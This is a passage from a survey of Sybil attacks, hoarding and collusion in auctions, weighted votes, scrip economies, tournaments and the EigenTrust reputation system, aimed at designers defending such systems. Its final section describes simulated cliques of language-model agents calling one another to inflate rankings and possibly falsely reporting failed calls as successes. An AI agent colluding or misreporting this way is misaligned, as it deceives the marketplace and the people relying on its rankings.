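The attack is risky if the attacker doesn't know the rival's bid. Had the rival bid 16, the two names would still have won, but they would have paid 7 each, or 14 in total, for a pair worth 8. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which the attacker gains without exaggerating its values. It values each item at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival bids 12 for the pair. Under one name the attacker pays 12, while two names that each bid 7 for one item pay 5 each, or 10 in total.

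Yokoo and colleagues call an auction false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under a single name is always a bidder's best choice. They prove that no such auction for combinations of items can always give the items to those who value them most. The figures from the first example are enough to follow the proof:

1. Two separate bidders each want one item at 9, and the rival bids 10 for the pair. An efficient auction sells to the two bidders. Either would still win with a bid just above 1, so the auction can't charge either of them more than about 1 without rewarding lies.
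2. A single bidder values each item at 9. It could pose as the two separate bidders and pay about 2 in total, so the auction can't charge it more than about 2 under its own name.
3. A bidder who values each item at 4 can now claim to value each at 9 and win the pair for about 2. But the rival values the pair at 10 and this bidder at only 8, so the items go to the wrong party.

An auction can be designed to resist false names at some loss of efficiency, which can be large. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) cites an earlier result that, under mild assumptions, a false-name-proof auction of m different items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value. This limit is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine.

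The trouble comes from bidders like the rival, who wants both items or neither. Yokoo and colleagues show that the VCG auction is false-name-proof if each additional bidder adds less value when more bidders are already present. This condition holds for identical units when no bidder values a further unit more than the one before. A fishery could safely use VCG to auction catch units to agents with such preferences, but not if some agents needed a minimum catch to make a trip worthwhile.

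Resistance to false names and resistance to coordinated groups (group-strategy-proofness) are independent properties, so a defender can't assume that an auction with one has the other.

In a weighted vote, a principal that uses several names must divide its weight among them, which can raise or lower its power. The usual measure of a voter's power is the Shapley–Shubik index, the probability that the voter brings a coalition up to the quota when voters join in random order. If two voters each have a weight of 2 and the quota is 4, each has a power of 1/2. If one splits into two names with a weight of 1 each, all three names are needed to reach the quota, so each has a power of 1/3 and the splitter has 2/3 in total. But with a quota of 3, the same split reduces the splitter's power from 1/2 to 1/3, because the other voter now needs only one of the two names.

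Aziz, Bachrach, Elkind and Paterson showed in 2011 that checking whether a beneficial split exists is computationally hard (NP-hard). Splitting does not change the outcome of a vote if the identities always vote together, so it benefits the agent only if the group divides something, such as a harvest, according to each identity's voting power.

### Identities that cost something

Douceur's attacker could multiply names almost freely, but registration usually costs something. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna consider a reward R that a group divides equally among names. A player with x names, facing y names that belong to others, gets

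Rx/(x + y) − cx

where c is the cost of a name. With R = 10, c = 0.1 and y = 3, one name earns 2.4 and two earn 3.8. The best number is 14, which earns 6.8. A similar calculation applies in a scrip system if extra names improve an agent's chance of being chosen for paid work.

In the five-agent pool, a second name raises an agent's share from 10 units to 16.7 if the others remain honest, so a fee would have to be at least 6.7 units to deter agents from adding one. Honest agents would pay the fee too, leaving them with 3.3 units each unless the group returned the money.

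A lower fee can leave agents worse off. If a name costs 1 unit, each of the five agents registers eight names in equilibrium. Each still gets 10 units but pays 8 of them in fees. A fee this low determines how many names each agent buys but does not stop them from buying extra ones.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's alternative is to reduce the total reward as more names appear. To ensure that an agent never gains by adding a second name, each name's share has to fall by at least half whenever someone adds a name. If a single name would get all 50 units, two names get at most 25 each, three get 12.5, and five get 3.1. Five honest agents would leave more than two thirds of the sustainable harvest untouched. If they knew that there were exactly five of them, the rule could give 10 units each to five names and start halving at the sixth. An attacker with two names would then get 5 + 5, the same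 as with one name. But each honest agent's share would also drop to 5, so an attacker that wanted to hurt the others could do so without losing anything.

Some rules are safe from fake identities only if those identities can't make binding commitments. In the two-firm market described earlier, each firm earns 16 by competing. If one firm registers as two sellers but still chooses their combined output, nothing changes. But if it can commit the two sellers to compete as independent firms, for example through a program it can't alter, the market has three competitors that earn 9 each. The firm that owns two of them earns 18, and its rival falls from 16 to 9. Salant and colleagues described the reverse case, in which firms lose by merging. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give this kind of competition as an example of a game that is Sybil-proof only without commitment.

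### Large exchanges and limited budgets

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies fake names in BRACE, an exchange where participants trade bundles of indivisible goods at calculated prices. Under certain regularity conditions, the gains from misreporting vanish as the market grows only if every principal's share of the names shrinks towards zero. Although a single name has almost no influence on prices in a large enough market, a principal that keeps a fixed share of the names, say 10 percent, can still profit however many names there are. Nag also finds that an allocation can be fair between names but unfair between the principals behind them, as with the nine names in the five-agent pool.

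*Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result. An adaptive clinching auction sells a divisible good to bidders with limited budgets while the price rises. Suppose 50 units are on sale and, at the current price, all the bidders but one can together afford only 40. That one bidder then secures ("clinches") 10 units at that price, and the auction continues with the unsold units.

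Zhang and colleagues prove that a bidder can't gain by splitting into several names in this auction, as long as the budgets it declares add up to no more than it really has. The rough reason is that two names with half the budget each can afford no more than one name with all of it, but each counts as competition for the other, which delays the point at which either can clinch anything. The auction also remains Pareto optimal, so no further trade could help one participant without hurting another. These results don't contradict the impossibility result of Yokoo and colleagues, which depends on bidders who want particular combinations of items.

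Zhang and colleagues mainly study blockchain markets, where a program trades with anyone at prices set by a formula. The condition on budgets is essential there, because if traders can overstate their budgets, no deterministic mechanism can both resist manipulation and achieve even a weak form of efficiency. In practice, the mechanism can prevent overstatement by holding each trader's money in advance.

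### What the remedies cost honest participants

An entry fee replaces the bad treatment that newcomers would otherwise face. If the group returns the fees to its members, little is lost overall, but those who stay only briefly don't get their money back. Differences in wealth are a bigger problem. In Friedman and Resnick's model with α = 0.1, suppose that money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee large enough to stop a rich player from cheating and re-registering is then worth about 111 units to a poor player. A poor player expects to earn only 10 in its whole time in the game, so it stays out. A fee of about 1.1 would keep poor players honest but would be too small to deter rich ones. The same problem applies to agents whose owners have very different budgets.

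Vouching costs little money but favours agents that already have connections. A strict limit on how much trust can flow through each member limits what an attacker can gain, but it also keeps out honest newcomers who know nobody.

If influence is proportional to stake, a deposit that a member can lose for misconduct, splitting the deposit across ten names brings no extra votes. But wealthy members get more influence, and everyone has to lock up funds that they could have used elsewhere. Somebody also has to decide when a member forfeits its deposit, and the rule for doing so can itself be attacked. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, study networks in which members take on extra duties backed by their deposits. A principal in such a network can attack with several names together, or attack with some and keep the others out of it. They prove that no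 penalty rule prevents both kinds of attack.

Proof of personhood limits each living person to one identity, ideally without revealing who the person is. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version in which an intermediary issues each person a single permanent pseudonym for a given community. The intermediary checks each person's identity, then uses encryption to sign the pseudonym without seeing it. The intermediary could still guess who is who if people used their new pseudonyms immediately. In their model, permanent pseudonyms restore almost full cooperation without dues or fees, because anyone who refuses one gives others a reason to distrust them.

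The intermediary still has to know that two applicants are different people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive and slow in a large system, and that the intermediary also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. One proposal is to hold events where each attendee gets one anonymous token. If all the events happen at the same time, they amount to Douceur's simultaneous test with a resource that people have in equal amounts, since nobody can be in two places at once. People who can't attend get no token.

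Such a token would identify the person behind a learning agent, so a group could give each person one share no matter how many agents that person ran. But people can lend or sell their tokens. A second token is worth 6.7 units a month to an agent in the five-agent pool, and someone with no interest in the fishery might sell one for much less.

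## Theory: hoarders, fake identities and colluders in one exchange economy

The Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op was a group of parents who looked after one another's children and paid in coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point many couples wanted to save more coupons, so they went out less and offered to babysit more. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so saving became harder for everyone. The co-op tried requiring couples to go out regularly, but this failed. It then issued more coupons, and couples went out again because they had enough in reserve. Eventually there were so many coupons that most couples felt rich and stopped babysitting, and those who wanted an evening out couldn't find a sitter.

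*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) retells this story as a warning to anyone who sets up a scrip system. It uses one model of such a system to study hoarding, Sybil identities and collusion. In this model, hoarders never help the other participants if the money supply is fixed, but Sybils and colluders sometimes do.

### How the model works

The model runs in rounds, each with four steps:

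1. The system selects one agent at random, which wants a service that costs one dollar of scrip. If the agent has no money, the round ends.
2. Each other agent is able to provide the service with probability β.
3. The agents that are able decide whether to volunteer.
4. The system picks one volunteer at random. The requester pays it a dollar and gains a benefit γ, while the volunteer bears a cost α, which is smaller than γ.

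Scrip has no value outside the system, so an ordinary agent wants it only to pay for services. It uses a threshold strategy, volunteering only when it has fewer than k dollars. A dollar earned today helps only once the agent would otherwise have run out, and the more money the agent has, the later that happens. For most of their Sybil and collusion figures, Kash and colleagues set the benefit at 1, the cost at 0.08 and the discount factor at 0.97 per unit of time, in which each agent makes one request on average. With these values, a dollar is worth earning only if the agent will need it within roughly 80 units of time.

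Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, prove that if agents are numerous and patient enough, there is an approximate equilibrium in which they all use thresholds above zero. An agent has little to gain from a more complicated strategy, even if it knows how much money everyone else has.

The thresholds and the average amount of money per agent determine how many agents have no money. If all agents are alike, the share holding i dollars is proportional to λ^i, for i from 0 to the threshold k, where λ is chosen to match the average. Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, derive this by showing that any transfer of a dollar between two agents is as likely as the reverse transfer, so every possible division of the money is equally likely in the long run. With a threshold of 4 and an average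 of 2 dollars, λ is 1, so a fifth of the agents hold each amount from 0 to 4 dollars.

Let ζ be the share of agents with no money. A round produces a gain of γ − α if the requester can pay and nothing if it can't, so

expected welfare per round = (1 − ζ)(γ − α)

This assumes that somebody is always willing and able to do the job. The assumption is reasonable in a large system. If 1,000 agents are willing and each can satisfy only 1 percent of requests, at least one can help 99.99 percent of the time.

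The formula explains the co-op's recession. If agents that hold 2 dollars on average raise their threshold from 4 to 10, the share with no money rises from 20 to 32 percent. Each agent raises its threshold to avoid running out, but the total amount of money is fixed, so larger reserves for some leave others with nothing.

### When extra money stops all trade

Issuing more money reduces ζ, but only up to a point. As the average amount of money per agent rises, more agents reach their thresholds and stop volunteering, which makes it easier for the rest to earn. Agents then need smaller reserves, so they lower their thresholds and stop volunteering sooner. Kash and colleagues prove that above a critical average, this process continues until every threshold is zero and nobody will work for money, which they call a monetary crash.

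The crash is abrupt. In one example from Kash and colleagues, with 10,000 identical agents, welfare rises until the average amount of money per agent is about 10.25 dollars, and the system has crashed by 10.5. The best money supply is just below the critical point, where a small mistake does the most damage, so they suggest staying somewhat further below it. A designer can adjust the price of a job instead of the money supply, since raising it from one dollar to two has the same effect as halving everyone's money.

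To stay below the critical point, the designer has to know who is in the system. Altruists, which work without pay, have the same effect as extra money because they reduce other agents' need to earn. If each altruist can satisfy 1 percent of requests, about 1,150 altruists are enough to make never working the best strategy for everyone else, under assumptions Kash and colleagues consider reasonable. This number doesn't depend on the size of the system.

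### Hoarders

Kash and colleagues model a hoarder as an agent with no threshold, which volunteers whenever it can, however much money it has. They mention anecdotal evidence that any currency attracts some hoarders. In SETI@home, a volunteer computing project, contributors worked hard to climb the rankings, and some returned fake results to climb higher.

Hoarding affects other agents in the same way as a cut in the money supply. Suppose that ordinary agents have a threshold of 4 and an average of 2 dollars, so that 20 percent are penniless. If hoarders absorb half of the money, the average falls to 1 dollar and λ falls to 0.57. About 46 percent of ordinary agents are then penniless, so the system satisfies 54 percent of their requests instead of 80 percent. If they respond by raising their threshold to 5, the penniless share rises to 48 percent.

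If one agent in ten hoards but still makes requests as often as the others, the hoarders end up with about a quarter of the money, and 28 percent of ordinary agents have none.

Kash and colleagues prove that, for a fixed money supply, adding hoarders never increases welfare. Turning an ordinary agent into a hoarder amounts to raising its threshold to infinity. When some agents raise their thresholds, earning becomes harder for the rest, so their best reply is to raise their own thresholds or keep them the same. Higher thresholds never reduce the share of agents with no money. The proof concerns the equilibrium with the highest thresholds, which agents reach if they start out always willing to work and then adjust to one another.

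A designer can offset the hoarding by issuing more money or cutting the price. In the example where hoarders hold half of the money, halving the price lets the remaining dollar per agent buy two jobs, and the share of agents with no money returns to 20 percent. One adjustment is enough only if the hoarders also spend. Kash and colleagues say their analysis would change little if hoarders never made requests, but such hoarders would permanently remove every dollar they earned from circulation. With a fixed supply and a fixed price, they would eventually hold all the money, so the designer would have to keep issuing more or cutting the price.

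Hoarders can also be useful because they prevent crashes. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2007), an earlier version of the analysis, explains why. In a crash, a dollar is worthless because nobody will accept it. A hoarder always accepts it, so an agent with one dollar can still buy a service, and earning that dollar is worthwhile if the service is valuable enough. With no risk of a crash, the best response to hoarders in the model is to issue an unlimited amount of money. Kash and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since people probably hoard scrip only while it is scarce.

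Issuing new money to offset hoarding carries a further risk, because the hoarded money still exists. Suppose the designer in the example issues enough to bring ordinary agents back to an average of 2 dollars, and the hoarders then spend everything they have stored. The average rises to 3, which could be above the critical point. If the hoarders had become ordinary agents, they would also no longer accept unwanted money. An attacker could do this deliberately by hoarding until the designer compensates, then spending the stored money all at once.

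To choose the right correction, the designer has to estimate how many agents hoard. Kash and colleagues show how to infer thresholds from the distribution of money. Among agents that are equally likely to earn and to spend, the logarithm of the share holding i dollars changes linearly with i, except for a drop just after each threshold that some group of agents uses. In their example, one group has a threshold of 13 and another of 20, and the drop comes just after 13. Hoarders should appear as a tail beyond the ordinary thresholds. But a principal that spread its savings over many names would look like many poor agents, so this method can miss a hoarder that uses Sybils.

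### Sybil identities

Friedman and colleagues point out that scrip is Sybil-proof in a naive sense. If new members start with no money, a principal with ten names still has to do ten jobs to earn ten dollars. Extra names do help indirectly, because the system picks a volunteer at random and a principal with several names is more likely to get the job.

The benefit depends on R, an agent's chance of earning a dollar in a round when it volunteers, divided by its chance of wanting a service in that round. Kash and colleagues show that the long-run share of its requests that the agent can pay for is

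(R − R^(k+1)) / (1 − R^(k+1))

or k/(k + 1) if R is exactly 1. Doubling the number of names doubles R. The table shows the share of requests satisfied for an agent with a threshold of 4, if other agents don't react. One of the agents has as many chances to earn as to spend, and the other has half as many.

| Number of names | R = 1 with one name | R = 0.5 with one name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% |
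| 2 | 97% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 92% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 97% |

With the values given earlier, each satisfied request is worth 0.92 after subtracting the effort of the work that paid for it. For the agent that starts with R = 1, a second name is therefore worth 0.15 per unit of time and a third only 0.02. A fee of 0.05 per name would stop it at two names, and a fee of 0.16 would deter it from adding any. A second name is worth less when there is more money in the system. With an average of 3 dollars instead of 2, the agent already pays for 95 percent of its requests, so a second name is worth only 0.04 and the 0.05 fee is enough to deter it from adding one.

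This is why Kash and colleagues expect a modest cost to deter most Sybils. But the cost has to be in place early, because each new Sybil makes the next one more attractive to somebody else. As more principals register extra names, those with a single name get fewer jobs and their R falls. For an agent with R = 0.5, a second name is worth 0.29, so the fee of 0.16 no longer deters it.

The effect of Sybils on welfare depends on how many agents have them. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) calculates equilibria for 10,000 identical agents with an average of 4 dollars. If 40 percent of the agents have two Sybils each, welfare is lower than if none do. If only 20 percent have Sybils, total welfare rises once each of them has at least two, but agents without Sybils are still worse off. Those agents benefit only if the others have at least eight Sybils each.

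More Sybils can do less harm because their owners find work so easily that they need little money in reserve. The owners quickly reach this low threshold and stop competing for jobs. They can also almost always pay for a service, which creates more work for everyone else. The benefit disappears when too many agents have Sybils, because the owners then compete with one another and raise their thresholds again. In the example with two Sybils each, this happens when about a third of agents have them.

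A designer shouldn't rely on this benefit. When a fifth of agents have one Sybil each, the system in the example crashes when agents hold an average of 9.5 dollars, which would be close to ideal without Sybils. Kash and colleagues also prove that if all agents are otherwise alike, the designer can do better without Sybils than with them by choosing the right amount of money. The proof sets the money supply so that every agent finds work as easily as the Sybil owners did.

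Mistaking Sybils for new members can also cause a crash. Suppose 10,000 agents hold an average of 8 dollars each, and a fifth of them register one extra name. If the designer counts 12,000 members and issues enough money to keep the average at 8 dollars per name, the real average rises to 9.6 dollars per agent, which is above the level at which this system crashes.

Adjusting the price instead of the money supply allows another attack. Friedman and colleagues suggest lowering the price as membership grows, so that new members can join with no money. A principal could then do a job for one dollar when there are 1,000 members and register 1,000 more names. The price would fall to 50 cents, and its dollar would buy two jobs. It could repeat the attack by removing the names before it next works and restoring them before it next spends. Friedman and colleagues don't calculate the effect of this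 attack, but they note that in a large network it would take many Sybils to change the price noticeably.

### Colluders

The colluders in this model are agents of the same type that share their money and try to maximise their combined welfare. They can gain without making outsiders worse off, so they aren't necessarily a cartel in the sense used for the five-agent pool.

Sharing money helps colluders because a member who has none can still make a request if a partner can pay. Kash and colleagues treat the group as a single agent whose threshold is somewhat lower than the sum of its members' separate thresholds. An agent acting alone with R = 1 and a threshold of 4 has 80 percent of its requests satisfied and holds 2 dollars on average. A pair with a joint threshold of 6 has 86 percent satisfied but holds only 1.50 dollars per member, which leaves more money for outsiders.

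Suppose that half of the agents in a large system form pairs like this, while the other half, the outsiders, keep a threshold of 4 and the average stays at 2 dollars. The outsiders then have more money among them, so they can pay for more services and reach their threshold sooner, which raises R to about 1.13 for everyone. Outsiders now satisfy 85 percent of their requests instead of 80, and the pairs satisfy 91 percent.

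Larger groups can also serve one another without using scrip. This helps the members but takes work away from outsiders, who still tend to be better off than they would be without collusion. A group large enough to satisfy many of its own requests needs so little scrip that it can use a very low threshold. It then rarely competes for outside jobs, and outsiders start to gain again. As with Sybils, lower thresholds can cause a crash if the money supply is close to the critical point.

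The benefit to outsiders depends on colluders volunteering only for jobs they can do themselves. If a colluder can accept any job that a partner can do, the partners act as Sybils for one another and take jobs from outsiders. Kash and colleagues think this is plausible when the service is computation, since an agent can easily pass on the task and return the answer. It is less plausible for a piece of a file, which the middleman would have to download and then upload again.

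Kash and colleagues expect colluding groups to be small in practice, because members that trusted one another to share work fairly wouldn't need scrip. The designer could give everyone much of the benefit of colluding by offering loans, so that an agent with no money could make a request and pay later. But a borrower could escape its debts by whitewashing (rejoining under a new identity), so lending would need protection against the free identities that also make Sybils possible.

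### Changing the assumptions

The favourable result for collusion depends most heavily on the fixed price. If agents can set prices and many of them can do each job, competition should keep the price roughly constant, and Kash and colleagues expect their analysis still to apply. If only a few agents can do a job, they can form a cartel and raise the price. Doubling the price would hurt outsiders in the same way as halving their money. The designer couldn't fix this by issuing more scrip, because the cartel could raise the price again. Kash and colleagues therefore recommend that many systems use one fixed price or a small set of fixed prices.

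Flexible prices would also change the other results. Extra money would cause inflation instead of a crash, although speculation could still produce booms and busts. If hoarders took money out of circulation, prices could fall until the remaining money bought as much as before, so the designer might not have to do anything. But agents would have to bargain over each job, and Kash and colleagues think this extra work could outweigh the benefits where prices would have been fairly stable anyway.

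The model also has only one service, and an agent's ability to provide it in one round is independent of its ability in the next. Real agents specialise, and an agent that lacks a file today will probably lack it tomorrow. A small group that permanently controls a rare service has far more power than any group in the model.

Sybils benefit because volunteers are chosen at random, but changing that rule can create new problems. Kash and colleagues suggest favouring volunteers with little money, which would help agents before they run out. A principal could exploit this rule by dividing its savings among many names so that each looks poor. If requesters instead choose providers by advertised features such as connection speed, providers have a reason to lie about those features.

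Hoarding is much harder to correct when the hoarded resource is a depletable stock. The designer can easily replace stored scrip, and the hoarder's savings don't reduce anyone's ability to work. Fish taken from a shared pool are harder to replace, and taking them leaves fewer for others to catch. Even when the hoarded resource is scrip, replacing it is risky if it gives its holder the right to catch fish, because the hoarder can still use it later. Suppose the five-agent pool issues 50 catch permits a month, a hoarder stores 20 of them, and the designer issues 20 replacements. After two months the hoarder has 40 permits. If it uses them all in the third month, when the usual 50 are also used, the harvest is 90 units and the pool regrows only to 20.

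The results also depend on agents being patient and numerous. Impatient agents won't work for a dollar that they expect to spend much later, so if they discount the future heavily enough, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody works. The theorems also assume that each agent has almost no effect on the whole economy. In simulations with 1,000 agents that began with either nothing or 5 dollars each, the distribution of money came very close to the predicted one after about three rounds per agent, but those agents followed a fixed threshold instead of learning one. In a group of five, a single hoarder could hold most of the money, and the averages used in the model would be unreliable.

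Kash and colleagues leave open what happens when a small group follows an arbitrary strategy, a question they consider particularly relevant to attackers. Their Sybil owners and colluders want more service, and their hoarders want more money. An attacker that wanted to stop all trade might accept losses that none of these agents would, for example by registering more Sybils after they stopped bringing it a net benefit.

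## Simulations with fixed strategies: tournaments and file-sharing networks

In 2004, a team of programs won a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament by having some members lose points to benefit a teammate. The event recreated two tournaments that Robert Axelrod had organised two decades earlier, both won by tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In simulations like these, each program follows rules its designers wrote in advance, so the experimenter knows which programs are colluding and how.

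### The Southampton teams

Each program in the tournament plays every other program and a copy of itself, and the highest total score wins. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The anniversary events changed Axelrod's rules by adding noise, which sometimes reversed a program's move, and by letting researchers enter more than one program.

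In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain how a group from the University of Southampton used the second change. In 2004, when entries were unlimited, the group submitted 112 programs in four teams of 28. One of these won, scoring 13 percent more than the second-placed competitor. In 2005 the rules allowed 20 programs per institution, and the group's single team won the noisy event by 5 percent.

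Each team had one leader, and the other members played partly to raise its score. A member began every game with a fixed sequence of moves and compared its opponent's moves with the team's codes. If the opponent was another member, both cooperated for the rest of the game. If it was the leader, the member cooperated and the leader defected, which earned the leader 5 points a round. Against anyone else, the member always defected.

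Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that the Southampton entry had beaten the long-term winner, tit-for-tat. But the winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its victory is stronger evidence for the value of helpers than for a better way to play.

An outsider that copied the leader's code could have exploited the members too. To prevent this, the leader and the members used different codes. An outsider played the leader only once, so it had little chance to learn the leader's code. Members also checked that a supposed teammate kept cooperating, and defected if it didn't.

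### Recognising a teammate despite noise

If each move has a one in ten chance of going wrong, two programs with a code of L moves both complete it without error with probability 0.9^(2L), so shorter codes are more reliable. But an outsider is more likely to match a short code by accident. With one code for the leader and another for the members, a random sequence matches one of them with probability 2/2^L.

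The best code length without noise was about seven moves, but with noise, two teammates using a seven-move code would recognise each other only 23 percent of the time. The group therefore turned to error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable channels. The 2005 team used a code with 32 possible sequences of 15 moves, any two of which differ in at least seven places. A sequence with up to three errors is still closer to the intended sequence than to any other, so a teammate can identify the intended one.

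| Code | Opening moves | Teammates recognise each other | Random opening matches a team code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error correction | 3 | 53% | 25% |
| Hamming code (2004) | 7 | 72% | 13% |
| BCH code (2005) | 15 | 89% | 6% |

The longest code uses 15 of the 200 rounds in each of the group's test games, but reliable recognition more than made up for those rounds. With the 15-move code, the leader of a five-program team scored 22 percent more than ordinary tit-for-tat, compared with 14 percent more with the three-move code.

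### How many helpers a leader needs

Suppose that a share s of the leader's opponents yield 5 points a round and the rest yield x. The leader then averages 5s + (1 − s)x, and beats a rival that averages r once

s > (r − x) / (5 − x)

In a noisy test tournament of 18 ordinary programs, tit-for-tat averaged 2.245 points. The best program, Gradual, averaged 2.410 by retaliating more heavily each time its opponent defected. With these averages, the leader needs helpers to make up 6 percent of its opponents to match Gradual.

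The helpers also lower the rival's score by defecting against it. If the rival gets y points a round from each helper, the condition becomes

s > (r − x) / [(r − x) + (5 − y)]

With y = 1, the threshold falls to 4 percent. Noise raises it to 4.9 percent, because errors reduce what the leader gets from a helper to about 4.4 points and let a rival that plays tit-for-tat get about 1.2.

The simulations come close to this estimate, even though the estimate ignores failed recognitions and the points lost to signalling. With one helper among 20 programs, or 5 percent, the leader averaged 2.344 and Gradual 2.347. With two helpers among 21 programs, the leader averaged 2.427 and Gradual 2.298, and the team won 86 percent of tournaments. With four helpers, it won 96 percent.

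The results near the threshold are less certain. Rogers and colleagues report that a leader with one helper won 48 percent of noisy tournaments, but an earlier account by the same group, *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Tournament* (2006), gives 22 percent. The two accounts' figures for larger teams are much closer.

One defence is to hold repeated tournaments and remove low-scoring programs between them, so that the helpers drop out. Rogers and colleagues cite work showing that this is moderately effective without noise. With noise it can backfire, because the helpers do well. In a team of five, each helper loses points to only one leader but gains from reliable cooperation with the other three helpers. These helpers averaged about 2.29 points, more than any program outside the team.

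When Rogers and colleagues repeatedly removed the program with the lowest running total, the five-program team won every time, because its share of the population grew as outsiders dropped out. When they instead removed the program that scored lowest in the latest tournament, the team won 55 percent of the time, mainly because the outcome became more random. The next most successful program still won only 20 percent of the time.

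### A cartel with one owner

The University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* described the programs as colluding rather than competing. The programs acted like a cartel, but one group of researchers controlled them all, as in a Sybil attack.

Independent agents would have had trouble keeping such an agreement. A helper got nothing in each round against the leader and could have earned a point by defecting. However much an independent agent valued the future, it would have no reason to accept this unless the leader repaid it somehow. The Southampton helpers needed no repayment because the group cared only that one of its programs won.

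It was not quite a Sybil attack either, because the organisers had invited multiple entries, so the group did not have to pretend to them that its programs were independent. Only the opposing programs could not identify which entries belonged together.

The limit of 20 entries per institution would not stop 20 institutions from each entering one program that used a shared code. But they would then be a real cartel, and 19 of them would have to agree to help the twentieth win.

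### How EigenTrust combines ratings

A program in the tournament can judge an opponent only from their current game. In a file-sharing network, members can also use one another's experience. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a reputation system to help members, called peers, avoid fake or damaged files. It works in three steps:

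1. Each peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer j, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. Peer i divides these numbers by their total, so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1. The share it gives to j is c_ij. A peer therefore can't gain influence by reporting enormous ratings.
3. The network repeatedly updates every peer's overall trust score t_j until the scores settle:

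t_j ← (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j

The first term gives more weight to ratings from trusted peers. The second gives a fixed share a of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, where p_j is peer j's portion of that share. Favoring these peers makes the scores asymmetric, so the theorem against symmetric reputation scores does not apply to EigenTrust.

A simple calculation shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose that colluders trust only one another and that honest peers mistakenly give them a share ε of their trust. If none of the colluders is pre-trusted, their share of all trust settles at

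m = (1 − a)ε / [a + (1 − a)ε]

With a = 0, the colluders get all the trust, because it flows into their group and never leaves. With a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, they get 8 percent, or 31 percent if they behave well enough to raise ε to 0.05. Choosing the pre-trusted peers badly can do more damage than a few misplaced ratings. If ε stays at 0.01 but one of three equally weighted pre-trusted peers belongs to the group, the colluders get 39 percent.

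### Testing EigenTrust against colluders

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added colluders that always served bad files. When colluders made up 40 percent of the network and peers chose sources at random, about 87 percent of downloads were bad. When peers favoured sources with high trust scores, the share fell to about 10 percent. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining bad downloads to good peers' mistakes. Without pre-trusted peers, collusion greatly increased the attackers' scores.

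The colluders did more damage when they sometimes served good files. In a network of 53 good peers and 20 colluders, bad downloads peaked at 28 percent when the colluders served good files half of the time. The drawback for the colluders is that they have to supply some of the good files they want to keep off the network.

Colluders needed fewer good uploads when they divided the work. Some acted as spies, serving only good files, so other peers had no direct reason to distrust them. The spies passed all the trust they earned to partners that served bad files. Causing 5,000 bad downloads this way required 400 good uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when each colluder mixed good and bad files.

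These results assume that the network calculates the scores correctly. In practice, peers would calculate one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group with more than 40 percent of the peers could influence those calculations, but the simulations don't include this influence.

Kamvar and colleagues discuss a Sybil attack but did not simulate it. New peers start with a trust score of zero, so the system picks a zero-trust source 10 percent of the time to let newcomers prove themselves. An attacker can exploit this by whitewashing, which means serving one bad file under each name and then switching to a new name. If 1,000 fake newcomers compete equally with five honest ones, the honest ones get only about 0.5 percent of the downloads reserved for newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create,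 for example by requiring each one to solve a puzzle that is difficult for a computer.

### Ranking agents by use and performance

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) applies a similar method to a proposed marketplace where language-model agents hire one another. Its system, AgentRank-UC, gives each agent a usage score x, based on which agents call it, and a competence score y, based on the success, quality, speed, cost and risk of those calls. The final score is proportional to x^p y^(1−p), where p sets the weight on usage.

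To test it, they simulated a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that called one another frequently to look popular. The agents followed fixed behaviour profiles instead of using real language models. The table gives the ranges at the end of the simulation across three kinds of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of total score | Average competence of top ten agents outside the clique |
|---|---|---|
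| Usage only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Observed success rate | 6–7% | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC resisted the clique better than usage alone, but not as well as competence alone. Krishanamachari and Rajesh include usage because they expect it to help when performance data are sparse and noisy.

The attack they tested was fairly mild. Clique members called one another many times, but the simulation drew each call's outcome from the agent's true ability. In the proposed marketplace, the calling agent would report the outcome, so clique members could also claim that failed calls had succeeded. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggested random audits to catch false reports but did not test whether audits would stop the clique.

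They also prove a limit on the clique's final score, but the proof assumes that calls within the clique don't change the competence ratings. Those ratings multiply performance by the number of calls, so extra calls can raise both scores. As in EigenTrust, the system then divides each caller's ratings by their total, so an agent that calls only other clique members gives them all of its competence rating, however badly they perform.

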